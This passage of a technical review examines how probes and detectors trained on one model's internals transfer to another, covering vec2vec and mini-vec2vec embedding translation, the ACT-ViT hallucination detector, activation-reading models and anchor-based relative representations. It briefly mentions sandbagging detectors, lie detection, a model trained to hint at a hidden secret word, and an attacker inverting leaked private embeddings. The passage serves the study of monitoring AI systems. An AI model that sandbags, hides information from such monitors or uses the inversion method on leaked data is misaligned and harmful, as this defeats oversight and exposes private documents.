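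Rangwani and colleagues study the shape of the loss instead. A minimum is smooth if small changes to the weights barely increase the loss, and sharp if they increase it a lot. They found that smooth minima of the label loss were associated with steadier training and higher accuracy on the target. In one transfer they examined, the label loss became sharper late in training as accuracy fell. This is another possible explanation for the decline Zhao and colleagues observed.

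Sharpness-aware minimisation is a method for finding smoother minima. It moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies this gradient to the original weights. It was tested on each of the two losses in a transfer from artworks to clip art.

| Loss made smoother | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54.3% |
| Label loss only | 55.7% |
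| Domain loss only | 51.0% |
| Both | 54.9% |

Smoothing the domain loss hurt performance because it made the discriminator less accurate, which gave the encoder a poorer estimate of how the domains differed. So Rangwani and colleagues smooth only the label loss. Across all twelve Office-Home pairs, this raised CDAN's accuracy from 68.4% to 69.5% with a convolutional network and from 79.3% to 82.4% with a vision transformer. The gain may be larger with the transformer because vision transformers tend to reach sharper minima. These gains may not carry over to probes, where the language model stays fixed and only the small adapters and classifiers are trained.

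Both groups also found that plain stochastic gradient descent works better here than Adam, a common default optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. In Acuna and colleagues' digit experiments, Adam diverged at learning rates above 0.001. Rangwani and colleagues found that Adam reached sharper minima and lower accuracy on the target. Switching optimisers takes little effort, so it makes sense to try this before either of the other remedies.

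All of these remedies still require someone to choose settings. Rangwani and colleagues used a different ρ for each benchmark and know of no automatic way to choose it. In their digit experiments, Acuna and colleagues chose the learning rate and λ by accuracy on the target of one transfer and reused them for the reverse transfer. For probes, the closest equivalent would be to choose the settings on a target model that has labels and reuse them on one that doesn't.

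## vec2vec: adversarial alignment without shared inputs

Adversarial training can make two models' features look alike and still match the wrong examples, for instance by swapping two classes. Labels or paired inputs would rule out such a match, but sometimes neither is available. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, developed vec2vec for this case. It translates between text encoders, models that turn a whole text into one vector, called its embedding. Developers train encoders to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors, but two encoders can still give the same text unrelated vectors.

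Jha and colleagues consider an attacker who has a leaked database of embeddings of private documents, but has neither the documents nor the encoder that produced the embeddings. The attacker can run a second encoder on any text, and tools exist for extracting information from that encoder's embeddings. To use them, the attacker first has to translate the leaked vectors into the second encoder's space. The attacker can't embed the same text with both encoders to learn this translation, because they can't run the first one.

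vec2vec builds on a 2017 technique by Conneau and colleagues, who used adversarial training to align the word embeddings of two languages without a dictionary. The approach suits words because most words in one language have a counterpart in the other, whereas the texts in one collection may have no counterparts in another.

### Adapters and a shared backbone

Each encoder has an input adapter A, which maps its embeddings into a shared space, and an output adapter B, which maps shared vectors back. Between them is a backbone T, a small network that both encoders use. For an embedding u from encoder 1:

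shared vector = T(A₁(u))

translation into encoder 2's space: F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

reconstruction in encoder 1's own space: R₁(u) = B₁(T(A₁(u)))

The translation and the reconstruction differ only in the last adapter. F₂ and R₂ do the same for embeddings from encoder 2.

Training uses four discriminators. Two, one for each encoder's space, learn to tell real embeddings from translated ones. The other two work on the shared vectors and train the adapters and backbone to remove signs of which encoder a vector came from. The domain-adversarial encoder in the earlier sections has the same goal, but it relies on a label loss to keep the features useful, and vec2vec uses three other losses instead.

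The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between u and R₁(u). Without it, the adapters could map every text to the same shared vector, which would leave no trace of which encoder was used but would also discard the text's content.

The cycle-consistency loss is the squared distance between an embedding u and F₂(F₁(u)), the result of translating u into the other space and back. It penalises translations that lose information or don't undo each other.

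The third loss preserves geometry. It is meant to keep the dot product of any two embeddings the same after translation as before, so that similar texts stay similar. (The printed formula compares dot products from two unrelated batches of texts, which is probably a slip.)

A small example shows which errors each loss can detect. Suppose encoder 1 places texts about sport, games and tax on a circle at 0°, 40° and 160°, and encoder 2 places them at 90°, 130° and 250°. The three topics are equally common, and the correct translation adds 90°.

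| Translation | Output discriminators | Cycle consistency | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 90°, then subtract 90° on the way back | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Swap sport and games in both directions | Pass | Pass | Fail: the product for sport and tax changes from −0.94 to −0.50 |
| Correct on the way out, swapped on the way back | Pass | Fail: sport comes back as games | Fail |
| Add 180°, then subtract 180° on the way back | Fail: encoder 2 has no texts at 180°, 220° or 340° | Pass | Pass |

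Only the geometry loss can detect the swap in the second row, because the return translation undoes the swap and so hides it from cycle consistency. Even all the losses together can miss an error. If the topics were at 0°, 120° and 240° in encoder 1, a translation that turned every vector 120° too far would satisfy them all and still get every text wrong. The method therefore works only if the embeddings form an asymmetric cloud with a similar shape in both encoders.

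### Scores and the hardest pairs

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two sets of a million short passages, one set per encoder, with no passage in both. The passages came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. To test a translator, they embedded new texts with both encoders and compared each translation with 8,192 real target embeddings, one of which belonged to the same text. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translations whose nearest neighbour is the correct embedding. They also report the correct embedding's mean rank, which is 1 for a perfect translator and about 4,096 for random guessing.

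Five of the encoders have a width of 768. GTE, E5 and Stella are built on BERT, GTR on T5, and Granite on RoBERTa. All three base models are older language models. The table gives top-1 accuracy, averaged over the directions in each group.

| Encoders | Directions | No translation | vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same backbone (GTE, E5, Stella) | 6 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Different backbones | 14 | 0% | 95% |
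| From CLIP to the five | 5 | not applicable | 32% |
| From the five to CLIP | 5 | not applicable | 16% |
| GTE and Qwen, among 1,024 candidates | 2 | not applicable | 90% |

The first row is almost no evidence of how well vec2vec works, since the unchanged embeddings already score 99.8%. The three BERT encoders presumably share a basis because they started from the same pretrained weights, much like a language model and its fine-tuned versions. The second row does test the method, and the result is remarkable given that vec2vec receives no pairs.

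Among the pairs with different backbones, E5 and GTR were the hardest, at 82% in one direction and 84% in the other. CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, was much harder. Translation between CLIP and either GTE or E5 reached at most 1% in both directions, while translation from Granite to CLIP reached 35% and from CLIP to Granite 72%. Qwen's encoder is 37 times the size of GTE and has a width of 2,560, so neither size nor width seems to be a barrier in itself.

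Accuracy also depends on the texts. Across the 14 directions between different backbones, it averaged 92% on tweets, though with only 800 candidates, and 21% on medical records, with 8,192 candidates. The medical records are very different from the Wikipedia passages used in training, and they may also resemble one another more closely.

The translators need many embeddings, but not a million from both models. Jha and colleagues used a million GTR embeddings and varied the number from GTE. Translation from GTE reached 92% with 500,000 GTE embeddings and 81% with 50,000, but only 1% with 10,000.

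### Failed seeds and ablations

These scores come from the best of several random starts. In a separate test, Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators between related encoders and 15 between unrelated ones, each for ten epochs. With related encoders, 14 of the 15 reached a top-1 accuracy of at least 80%, and the other reached 72%. With unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 reached 80%. (The paper prints the same pair, E5 to GTE, for both groups, so it is unclear which unrelated encoders they used.) Some of the other 12 might have reached 80% with longer training, but a full run takes one to seven days on a GPU.

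Someone without paired inputs also can't compute top-1 accuracy, so they need another way to recognise a good run. Low training loss is a natural guide, but the paper doesn't test how well it predicts accuracy.

The failures also make the ablations harder to interpret. In these tests, Jha and colleagues removed parts of the method for one pair of models with different backbones, translating from GTE to GTR.

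| Version | Mean cosine with the correct embedding | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vec2vec | 0.75 | 91% | 2.6 |
| No geometry loss | 0.58 | 0% | 4,197 |
| No cycle consistency | 0.50 | 0% | 3,941 |
| Neither of these two losses | 0.47 | 0% | 3,365 |
| No discriminators on the shared vectors | 0.49 | 0% | 3,897 |
| Untuned settings | 0.50 | 0% | 4,012 |

Every ablated version did little or no better than guessing, which Jha and colleagues take as evidence that each part is critical. But the paper's total of 25 fully trained translators seems to leave only one run per ablation. If one run in five succeeds, as in the test of unrelated encoders, five failures in a row would happen about a third of the time even if the removed parts made no difference. The three-topic example gives a separate reason to believe the geometry loss matters. No ablation removed the reconstruction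 loss, so its contribution is unknown.

The cosines in this table are misleading. A translator that ranks the correct text no better than chance still has a cosine of 0.58, because embeddings from the same encoder share a large component. Dar (2025) found in *mini-vec2vec* that the mean vector accounts for roughly 30% to 70% of an embedding's length, so any output close to that mean will have a fairly high cosine with every text's embedding.

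### mini-vec2vec: the same task without an adversary

Dar considered vec2vec compute-intensive, sensitive to its settings and prone to training failures, and replaced the adversarial training with a sequence of standard steps. The resulting map is a single matrix W that is close to orthogonal, meaning it is nearly a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

An orthogonal matrix already meets most of vec2vec's conditions. It preserves every dot product, so it needs no geometry loss. Its transpose reverses it exactly, so it needs no cycle-consistency loss either. All that remains is to find the rotation that places one cloud of embeddings on top of the other, which Dar does as follows:

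1. Subtract each encoder's mean embedding and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Divide each encoder's embeddings into 20 clusters. Compute the cosine between every two cluster centres, then look for the matching of the two sets of centres that makes these cosines agree best. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, so a search program starts from 30 random ones, improves each by swaps and keeps the best.
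3. Describe every text by its cosines with the 20 matched centres. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times and join the results, which gives 600 numbers for each text. A few bad matchings then do little harm.
4. For each text from encoder 1, find the 50 texts from encoder 2 with the most similar descriptions and average their embeddings. This average serves as an artificial partner, since the real one isn't in the data. Fit the orthogonal matrix that best maps the texts to their partners.
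5. Apply the matrix to a sample of 10,000 texts, find 50 new neighbours for each in encoder 2's space, refit, and average the old and new matrices. Repeat this 50 to 100 times.
6. Make one last correction using 500 clusters instead of individual texts.

After step 1 subtracts the means, the cosines between topics in the three-topic example are 0.54, −0.84 and −0.92 in both spaces. Only one matching in step 2 makes all three agree. If the topics were equally far apart, every cosine would be −0.50 and any matching would fit equally well, so mini-vec2vec, like vec2vec, could not tell which one was correct.

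Dar tested it on the five encoders of width 768, with about 26,000 texts per side, and ran every direction three times. The table compares its top-1 accuracy with vec2vec's published figures.

| Direction | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| E5 → GTR | 82% | 96% |
| GTR → E5 | 84% | 98% |
| GTE → GTR | 91% | 98% |
| GTR → GTE | 93% | 98% |
| Stella → GTR | 100% | 96% |
| Mean of all 14 directions between different backbones | 95% | 98% |

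The three runs agreed to within a percentage point, and each took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The method was unreliable only for the pair GTE and GTR. With 20 clusters, it often found a worse map for this pair, so Dar used 30. Even then, it occasionally failed from GTR to GTE, though top-1 accuracy in those cases was still around 90%.

For these encoders, neither the adversary nor vec2vec's non-linear layers were necessary. This may not hold for harder pairs. Dar did not test CLIP or Qwen, where the widths differ and a square orthogonal matrix can't be used until both encoders are brought to the same width.

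### A fixed classifier on translated vectors

Top-1 accuracy measures whether a translation identifies the right text, but a probe works only if a particular property stays where the probe was trained to read it. Jha and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to frozen transfer. They embedded the name of each possible attribute, such as a tweet's topic, with the target encoder and assigned each translated vector the attributes whose embeddings were most similar to it. Each attribute's embedding acts as the weights w of a linear classifier that was not trained on translated vectors.

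The tweet test used 19 topics and counted a success only if the closest one was correct. The medical record test used 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if any of the ten closest was correct. The table averages results over the 14 directions between different backbones.

| Texts | Untranslated | Translated | Target encoder's own embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11% | 30% | 29% |
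| Medical records | 9% | 20% | 89% |

On tweets, translation did not reduce accuracy, although accuracy on the target encoder's own embeddings was only 29%. On medical records, the same kind of classifier was right for 89% of the target encoder's own embeddings and only 20% of the translated ones. For a probe, the comparison with the last column is more important than the gain over untranslated embeddings, which Jha and colleagues emphasise. Between encoders with the same backbone, translation even lowered the average on medical records, from 66% to 53%.

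Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) ran a more direct test on image classifiers in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*. They trained two networks of the same design and fitted a rotation between their internal activations without using pairs. They then passed one network's rotated activations through the remaining layers of the other, which they left unchanged. Their method starts from a random rotation and, without an adversary, adjusts it to raise a score that measures how closely the two sets of activations overlap. The score counts distant points at first and only close ones later.

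| Images | Rotation fitted without pairs | Rotation fitted with 1,024 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 31.2% | 34.5% |

The results were only slightly worse without pairs, but these figures required 50 random starts for each collection, with the highest-scoring rotation kept. Narayanaswamy and colleagues call the method "highly unstable" and report that small changes to its settings can have large, unexplained effects. They also found that the highest-scoring runs had high accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the score can help to pick a good run when no pairs are available. The set-up was also favourable because the two networks had the same design and the same 1,024 images seem to have gone through both. Every point therefore had an exact counterpart, although the method didn't use this information.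 For more complex spaces, such as CLIP's, the researchers often still needed some known pairs.

### From sentence embeddings to activations

As of October 2026, no published work seems to have tested vec2vec or mini-vec2vec on the internal activations of language models, with or without a probe. *Direct Semantic Communication Between Large Language Models via Vector Translation* (Yang and Eshraghian, 2025) translated vectors from Llama-2-7B to Mistral-7B and included a cycle-consistency loss, but its main loss used paired vectors. It tested five prompts, found an average cosine similarity of 0.54 and did not try a probe. That similarity is weak evidence of successful translation, because failed versions of vec2vec reached 0.58. An online post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, does run probes across small language models, but it uses linear maps fitted by giving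 each model the same 10,000 prompts.

In principle, we could apply vec2vec by collecting activations from a source and a target model, training a translator from the target to the source, and running the source model's probe on the translated activations. Whether this would work depends first on whether the two models' activations have similar geometry. Training pushes encoders to place texts by meaning, so two good encoders should agree about which texts are similar. Language models are trained to predict the next token, which doesn't directly require dot products between intermediate activations to reflect meaning. Still, probes transferred well between Llama and Mistral when Bakker and Louizos described inputs by their distances to reference examples, so the two models' distances must agree fairly well, at least on trivia questions. But Bakker and Louizos ran the same reference examples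 through both models, and vec2vec would have to match the activations without shared examples, which is harder.

The property a probe reads may also be a small part of the activation. A typical vec2vec translation has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the correct vector, so its error perpendicular to that vector is 60% of the translation's length. The translation can still be closer to the correct text's vector than to those of 8,191 other texts, but the error could easily hide a property that shifts the activation by only a tenth of its length.

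A probe may also fail to transfer when its labels describe a model's behaviour. A perfect translator gives the vector that the source model would have computed for the same text, so a probe trained to predict the source model's mistakes would still predict those mistakes, and the target model may make different ones.

The two sets of activations must also come from similar texts. Jha and colleagues always drew both training sets from the same collection of passages. If one model's activations came from code and the other's from medical questions, the discriminators would push the translator to make the code activations resemble those for medical questions, much as they erase a property that occurs at different rates in two models.

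For most probes, it is simpler to use pairs, which anyone who can run both models can easily obtain by putting the same texts through each. Even a few pairs can work better than a sophisticated method that uses none. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), which aligns text with images, the unpaired method scored 0.435 with one text encoder on a measure of how well generated images match their captions, while a plain linear map fitted on 100 pairs scored 0.521. Unpaired alignment is mainly useful when someone has stored a model's activations but can no longer run the model or see the texts, as in the leaked database.

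## ACT-ViT: one detector with an adapter for each model

Adversarial training aligns a target model without labels, so it can match the wrong examples. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues introduce ACT-ViT, a hallucination detector that avoids this problem by using labels from every model. Each language model has its own adapter, and all the adapters feed one shared network. For a new model, the researchers keep the shared network and train an adapter from scratch.

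### The activation tensor

Most probes use the activation at one layer and one token. To find the best layer and token, Bar-Shalom and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe at each layer for six token positions. On questions about film roles, the best probe for Mistral-7B used layer 14 and the first token of the answer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, probes at that same layer and token had an AUROC about 7 points below each model's best probe. The signal was strongest near the middle of Mistral and Llama, but in the last layers of Qwen.

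ACT-ViT therefore uses the activations of all layers and all tokens in the answer. Together they form the activation tensor, a three-dimensional array of size

layers × tokens × width

The researchers treat this array like an image. Layers and tokens play the part of the image's height and width, and the entries of each activation that of its colour channels. The array can be very large. A 512-token answer from a model with 50 layers and a width of 4,096 gives about 105 million numbers, or 0.2 GB. ACT-ViT processes it in four steps:

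1. Cut or pad the answer to 100 tokens and divide the layers into eight groups. Within each group, keep the largest value of each entry. This step, called pooling, gives every model an array of 8 × 100 × width. At a width of 4,096 the array takes 6.25 MiB, according to *ActMap* (2026), which reran ACT-ViT for comparison.
2. Multiply each of the 800 remaining vectors by the model's adapter, a matrix W that maps the model's width to a shared width. One matrix serves all layers and tokens, because the residual stream gives them roughly the same basis.
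3. Divide the 8 × 100 grid into small patches, and turn each patch into a vector that includes its position.
4. Pass these vectors through the backbone, a vision transformer that all the models share. It combines information from the patches into one score.

To explain why each model needs its own adapter, Bar-Shalom and colleagues consider a reordering of the entries in a model's activations, which is a special case of the rotation in the first section. A linear adapter can undo any such reordering.

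But the adapter can't fully undo other rotations, because it comes after pooling, which takes the largest value in each coordinate and so depends on the basis. Suppose two layers in a group have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which pool to (1, 1). After a rotation by 45° they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which pool to (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the original pooled vector would give (0, 1.41) instead. Averaging the layers would avoid this mismatch. The loss may be small in practice, since neighbouring layers of a residual stream usually have similar activations.

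### Joint training on three models

The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered questions from five datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA with supporting documents, HotpotQA without them, a set of questions about film roles, and IMDB reviews to classify by sentiment. This gives 15 combinations of model and dataset, generally with 10,000 labelled training answers each. The labels record whether the model's answer was correct, so each model needs its own set of labels.

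Joint training minimises the label loss over all 15 training sets. Each adapter receives gradients only from its own model's answers, while the backbone receives them from all three models' answers. For comparison, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a separate ACT-ViT on each training set, as well as linear probes at the best layer and token. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five datasets. In the last row, the backbone was trained on the other two models, and only the adapter was trained on the model named in the column.

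| Detector | Mistral | Llama | Qwen | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.8% | 81.7% | 85.9% | 82.5% |
| Separate ACT-ViT | 81.8% | 82.5% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| Joint ACT-ViT | 83.1% | 83.9% | 89.6% | 85.5% |
| Frozen backbone, new adapter | 82.5% | 82.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% |

Joint ACT-ViT beat the linear probes by 3.1 points on average. Separate ACT-ViTs achieved 1.9 points of this gain, so most of it comes from using the whole tensor and a stronger classifier. Joint training added 1.1 points and improved 12 of the 15 combinations. Standard deviations across random seeds ranged from 0.05 to 0.63 points, so the average gain is probably real, though some of the gains on individual combinations may not be.

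Joint training gives each model's detector data from the other two models and four more datasets from the same model, so either or both could explain the gain. The paper has no version trained on all five datasets from a single model, which would show how much the other two models contribute.

A simpler network, ACT-MLP, had no adapters and received activations padded to a common width. It averaged 79.2% when trained separately and 79.4% when trained jointly, both below the linear probes. The missing adapters may explain why joint training barely helped, but ACT-MLP also lacks the vision transformer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the adapters' effect.

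### A new adapter for a new model

In the leave-one-model-out test, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained ACT-ViT on two models, then froze the backbone and trained a new adapter for the third, so only the backbone carried over unchanged.

With a new adapter, ACT-ViT beat the best linear probe in 13 of the 15 combinations, by about 2 points on average. But the probe is a weak comparison because it has no vision transformer and uses only part of the tensor. A separate ACT-ViT trained on the target model is a better comparison because it has the same design and learns from the same labels. The frozen backbone with a new adapter scored 84.7%, against 84.4% for the separate version, and did better in nine combinations. A backbone trained on other models therefore worked about as well as one trained on the target.

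Two details make the test easier than it sounds. The backbone had already been trained on all five datasets, using the other two models' answers, so only the model was new. The researchers also trained a separate adapter for each dataset, so we don't know whether an adapter fitted to a new model's trivia answers would work on its film answers.

In *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out with Deep Learning on Structured Data*, Fabrizio and Guy, two of ACT-ViT's developers, take the result as evidence that the backbone learned truthfulness patterns common to different models. This is plausible, but a trained adapter in front of a backbone with random weights might also do fairly well. Testing this setup would show how much the backbone's training matters.

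The number of labels needed to train an adapter for a new model is uncertain. The paper's claim that 5% to 10% of the training data can be enough applies to a new dataset on a model that already has an adapter. For Mistral on HotpotQA, 1,000 labelled answers were enough to beat a probe trained on 10,000, but the adapter had already been trained on Mistral's other datasets, and the backbone had also been trained on other models. An adapter for an unseen model starts from random weights, and for this case the paper reports results only with the full training sets of about 10,000 labelled answers per dataset, including 2,000 for choosing settings.

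With fewer labels, the adapter could overfit. If the shared width is 128, the embedding size used in joint training, Llama's adapter has 524,288 weights, 128 times as many as a linear probe. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, note that detectors of this kind can become less accurate when labels are scarce. Their method combines linear detectors trained on several datasets and improves AUROC by 6.8% with only 25 labelled questions from a new dataset. But because it adds weight vectors from one model's residual space, it can't combine detectors from different models without first aligning them.

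ACT-ViT may also be partly detecting how difficult a question is, and different models probably find the same questions difficult. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. On the TruthfulQA question set, AUROC was 79.3% within questions and 85.7% when answers to different questions were also compared. On the TyDiQA-GP question set, it was slightly higher within questions (85.3% against 84.1%), so difficulty can't explain all of the detector's success.

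LOS-Net, from the same developers as ACT-ViT, needs no adapter. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next tokens, sorted from highest to lowest, so its input has the same format for every model. Fabrizio and Guy report that it transferred very well to new models, without further training, in detecting whether a model had seen a text in training. In detecting hallucinations, ACT-ViT was more accurate than LOS-Net in all nine same-model comparisons, by 8 points on average. Sorted probabilities avoid the mismatch between bases, but they lack some of the information in the activations.

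### Useful features and revealing features

ACT-ViT closely resembles the λ = 0 baseline in the recipe for gradient reversal, where adapters and a shared classifier learn from labels alone. Fabrizio and Guy describe joint training as "pushing" the detector towards patterns that different models share. The label loss favours backbone features that help on every model, because gradients from all the models strengthen them, but it doesn't penalise features that reveal which model produced the activations.

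If models make errors at different rates, such a feature even lowers the label loss, because it lets the detector use a different baseline for each model. Joint training therefore avoids the errors that a detector with fully invariant features makes when it applies the same threshold to every model.

A detector that relies on a model's identity can fail badly on a single model, as the sandbagging detectors of Lin and colleagues did. Relying on identity can't explain ACT-ViT's results, because Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured AUROC within each model, where differences in baseline score between models have no effect.

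The backbone could also learn three different detectors and use the shared features to choose between them. The leave-one-model-out test doesn't rule this out, because a new adapter could map Qwen's activations to the region of the shared space that the backbone uses for Llama. Training a new classifier to identify the model from the shared features would show how much information about the model they contain, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues report no such test.

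If a detector has labelled examples from its target model, it may not matter whether the features reveal which model they came from. The labels also prevent the class swaps that an adversary can miss. Invariance would be more useful for a target without labels, where ACT-ViT has no way to train the adapter.

### Language models that read activations

A year before ACT-ViT, *Meta-Models* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) used a language model as the detector. Microsoft's phi-2 received activations from Llama-3.1-8B and answered yes-or-no questions about Llama's behaviour. The researchers used examples in Llama's prompt to get it to behave in a certain way, such as writing negative reviews. They then recorded its activations at selected layers and substituted them for the embeddings of placeholder tokens in phi-2's prompt.

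They trained phi-2 on tasks such as recognising sentiment, emotion and language, then tested whether it could detect when Llama was lying. Training on sentiment alone gave about 75% accuracy, but adding emotion and language identification reduced this to about 50%, which is chance. Each figure is an average of only two runs. In a second experiment with InternLM2.5-7B, accuracy also depended heavily on the training tasks.

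Costarelli and colleagues describe this as generalisation across model families because phi-2 and Llama have different developers and designs. Phi-2 was trained on Llama's activations before it was tested on them, so the experiment shows that a reader can learn to use another family's activations. It does not show whether a reader can read a model it has never been trained on.

Most later readers worked with only one model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer free-form questions about activations, including questions unlike those in training. In one test, the reader had to find a secret word that the target model had been trained to hint at but never state. These readers are fine-tuned copies of the model they read, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains, so they start with the same width and basis.

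According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a reader usually works better when it starts as a copy of its target than when it starts as another model. Some researchers see this as a sign that models have privileged access to their own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that a model already operates in its own representation space, whereas a different model needs additional alignment.

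*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) provides this alignment with adapters, much like ACT-ViT. Each adapter turns activations from one layer of one model into vectors that a shared language model, the reader, can take as part of its prompt. The adapter first learns to help the reader reconstruct the original text. Training then updates the adapter and a small set of weights added to the reader so that the reader can answer questions about the text. To add another model, researchers can freeze the reader and its added weights and train only a new adapter.

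They tested this by training a Qwen3-4B reader on Llama's activations. They then froze the reader and trained an adapter for Qwen3-4B's own activations. The answers scored 0.347 on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. A reader fully trained on Qwen's activations scored 0.344, and an activation oracle scored 0.234. Reusing the reader didn't lower the score in this test, but the new adapter still needed a lot of training. The default adapter has about 241 million weights, and the full training set contains 950,000 questions and answers. The questions are about the text, so the same set can be used for every model.

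These results don't show that a reader's ability to detect lies or mistakes transfers between models. The comparison used activations from layer 0, which have undergone little processing, and the questions tested what could be recovered from the input, not whether the model's own answer was right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that standard benchmarks for describing activations can be solved without any access to the target model's internals. A reader should therefore also be tested with the activations removed or swapped for those of another text, to check that its answers depend on them.

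## Relative representations: describing each input by its distance to shared examples

Relative representations replace an activation's coordinates with a list of its distances to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, which every model processes. If inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in another, the two models' lists will be similar even though the models' bases differ. Unlike ACT-ViT, this method doesn't require an adapter or labelled answers for each new language model.

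### Distances instead of coordinates

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues introduced the method in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). They trained the same small network several times to compress each image of a digit into two numbers and rebuild the image from them. Each run arranged the digits differently, but the arrangements were close to being rotated or mirrored copies of one another.

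To describe an input x, they compute the cosine of the angle between its activation and the activation of each anchor:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_k)))

With k anchors, the result has k entries whatever the model's width, and entry 17 refers to anchor 17 in every model.

Suppose two anchors have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new input has (0.6, 0.8). Each row of the table applies one change to the whole space, so all three vectors move.

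| Change to the space | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | New input | Angle to anchor 1 | Angle to anchor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 53.1° | 36.9° |
| Rotate by 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 53.1° | 36.9° |
| Swap the coordinates | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 53.1° | 36.9° |
| Double both coordinates | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 53.1° | 36.9° |
| Add 1 to the first coordinate | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 26.6° | 18.4° |
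| Double the first coordinate only | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) | 33.7° | 56.3° |

Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling leave the angles unchanged. The two models in the first section's example differ by a swap of coordinates, so a probe trained on relative representations would work equally well on both. Shifts, uneven stretching and most non-linear distortions change the angles, and the stretch in the last row also changes which anchor is nearer. A shift can therefore disrupt a probe that relies on anchors, although it is harmless for an ordinary linear probe. Moschella and colleagues point out that networks commonly include normalisation steps that centre their activations, which limits this problem.

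The method therefore assumes that two networks' spaces differ mainly by changes that preserve angles. Moschella and colleagues tested this on ELECTRA, RoBERTa and two versions of BERT, all of which are text encoders. They trained a classifier on one encoder's output, then applied it to another's without further training. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Task | Relative, same encoder | Ordinary features, new encoder | Relative, new encoder |
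|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question (TREC) | 88.1 | 21.5 | 75.9 |
| Topic (DBpedia) | 97.4 | 7.0 | 80.5 |
| Amazon reviews, coarse rating | 85.1 | 49.6 | 72.4 |
| Amazon reviews, fine rating | 48.9 | 19.0 | 33.2 |

Relative representations made transfer possible, but the classifiers still lost 12 to 17 points on a new encoder. Even on the encoder they were trained on, they scored 1 to 6 points lower than classifiers using ordinary features. The loss from switching encoders was larger on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Classifiers there scored 73 to 82 on the image encoder they were trained on and 31 to 62 on others. The angles were evidently similar across these encoders, but far from identical.

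### Anchored probes for language models

Bakker and Louizos apply the idea to probes that predict a language model's behaviour. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw anchors at random from the training texts (300 for trivia and maths, 600 for safety) and run them through every model.
2. For each text, join the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x). For Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries.
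3. Compute the angle between g(x) and each anchor's vector, in radians.
4. Train a linear probe on the source model's angles, then freeze it.
5. Compute the same angles in the target model and apply the probe.

The target model has to process the anchors once, but nobody has to label its outputs or train anything on them.

Using all layers avoids having to match the layers of one model to those of another. Rotating a layer still has no effect, because the dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of their dot products at each layer, which rotation doesn't change. Bakker and Louizos don't rescale the layers before joining them, so the layers with the largest activations, usually the later ones in language models, influence the angle most. Anchored probes on a single layer, chosen with data from the source models, did about as well, matching the all-layer probes on one safety dataset and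 trailing by 1.6 AUROC points on the other.

Increasing the number of anchors from 100 to 400 barely changed most trivia results and made results on the hardest trivia task slightly worse.

The scale of the angles can still differ between models. Before training, Bakker and Louizos standardise each angle by its mean and spread in the source model, and they keep these values for the target. In a spot check on the safety data, computing them from the target's own anchors instead changed a linear probe's AUROC by at most about one point. But a small neural network's transfer on one safety dataset averaged 57.7% with the source's values and 76.5% with the target's.

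### Three tasks and two pools of models

The trivia probes predicted either the option a model would choose or the correct option, as in the raw-transfer test between Llama and Mistral. For the safety task, each model replied to 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a curated safety collection, and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, which contains real user conversations. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled the replies, and the probes predicted its labels from the model's activations during the reply. For the maths task, each model solved problems from the MATH collection, and the probes used the first 128 tokens of each solution to predict whether it would be correct.

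The trivia and safety tasks used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama, one Mistral and three Qwen. Several of these solved too few maths problems to train a probe, so the maths task used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

Each model in a pool took a turn as the target. Direct transfer is the average result of the probes from all the other models. Source calibration instead tests each of these probes on the remaining source models, using their labels, and selects the one with the highest average AUROC. This selection doesn't use the target's labels.

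### Same-model, direct and calibrated results

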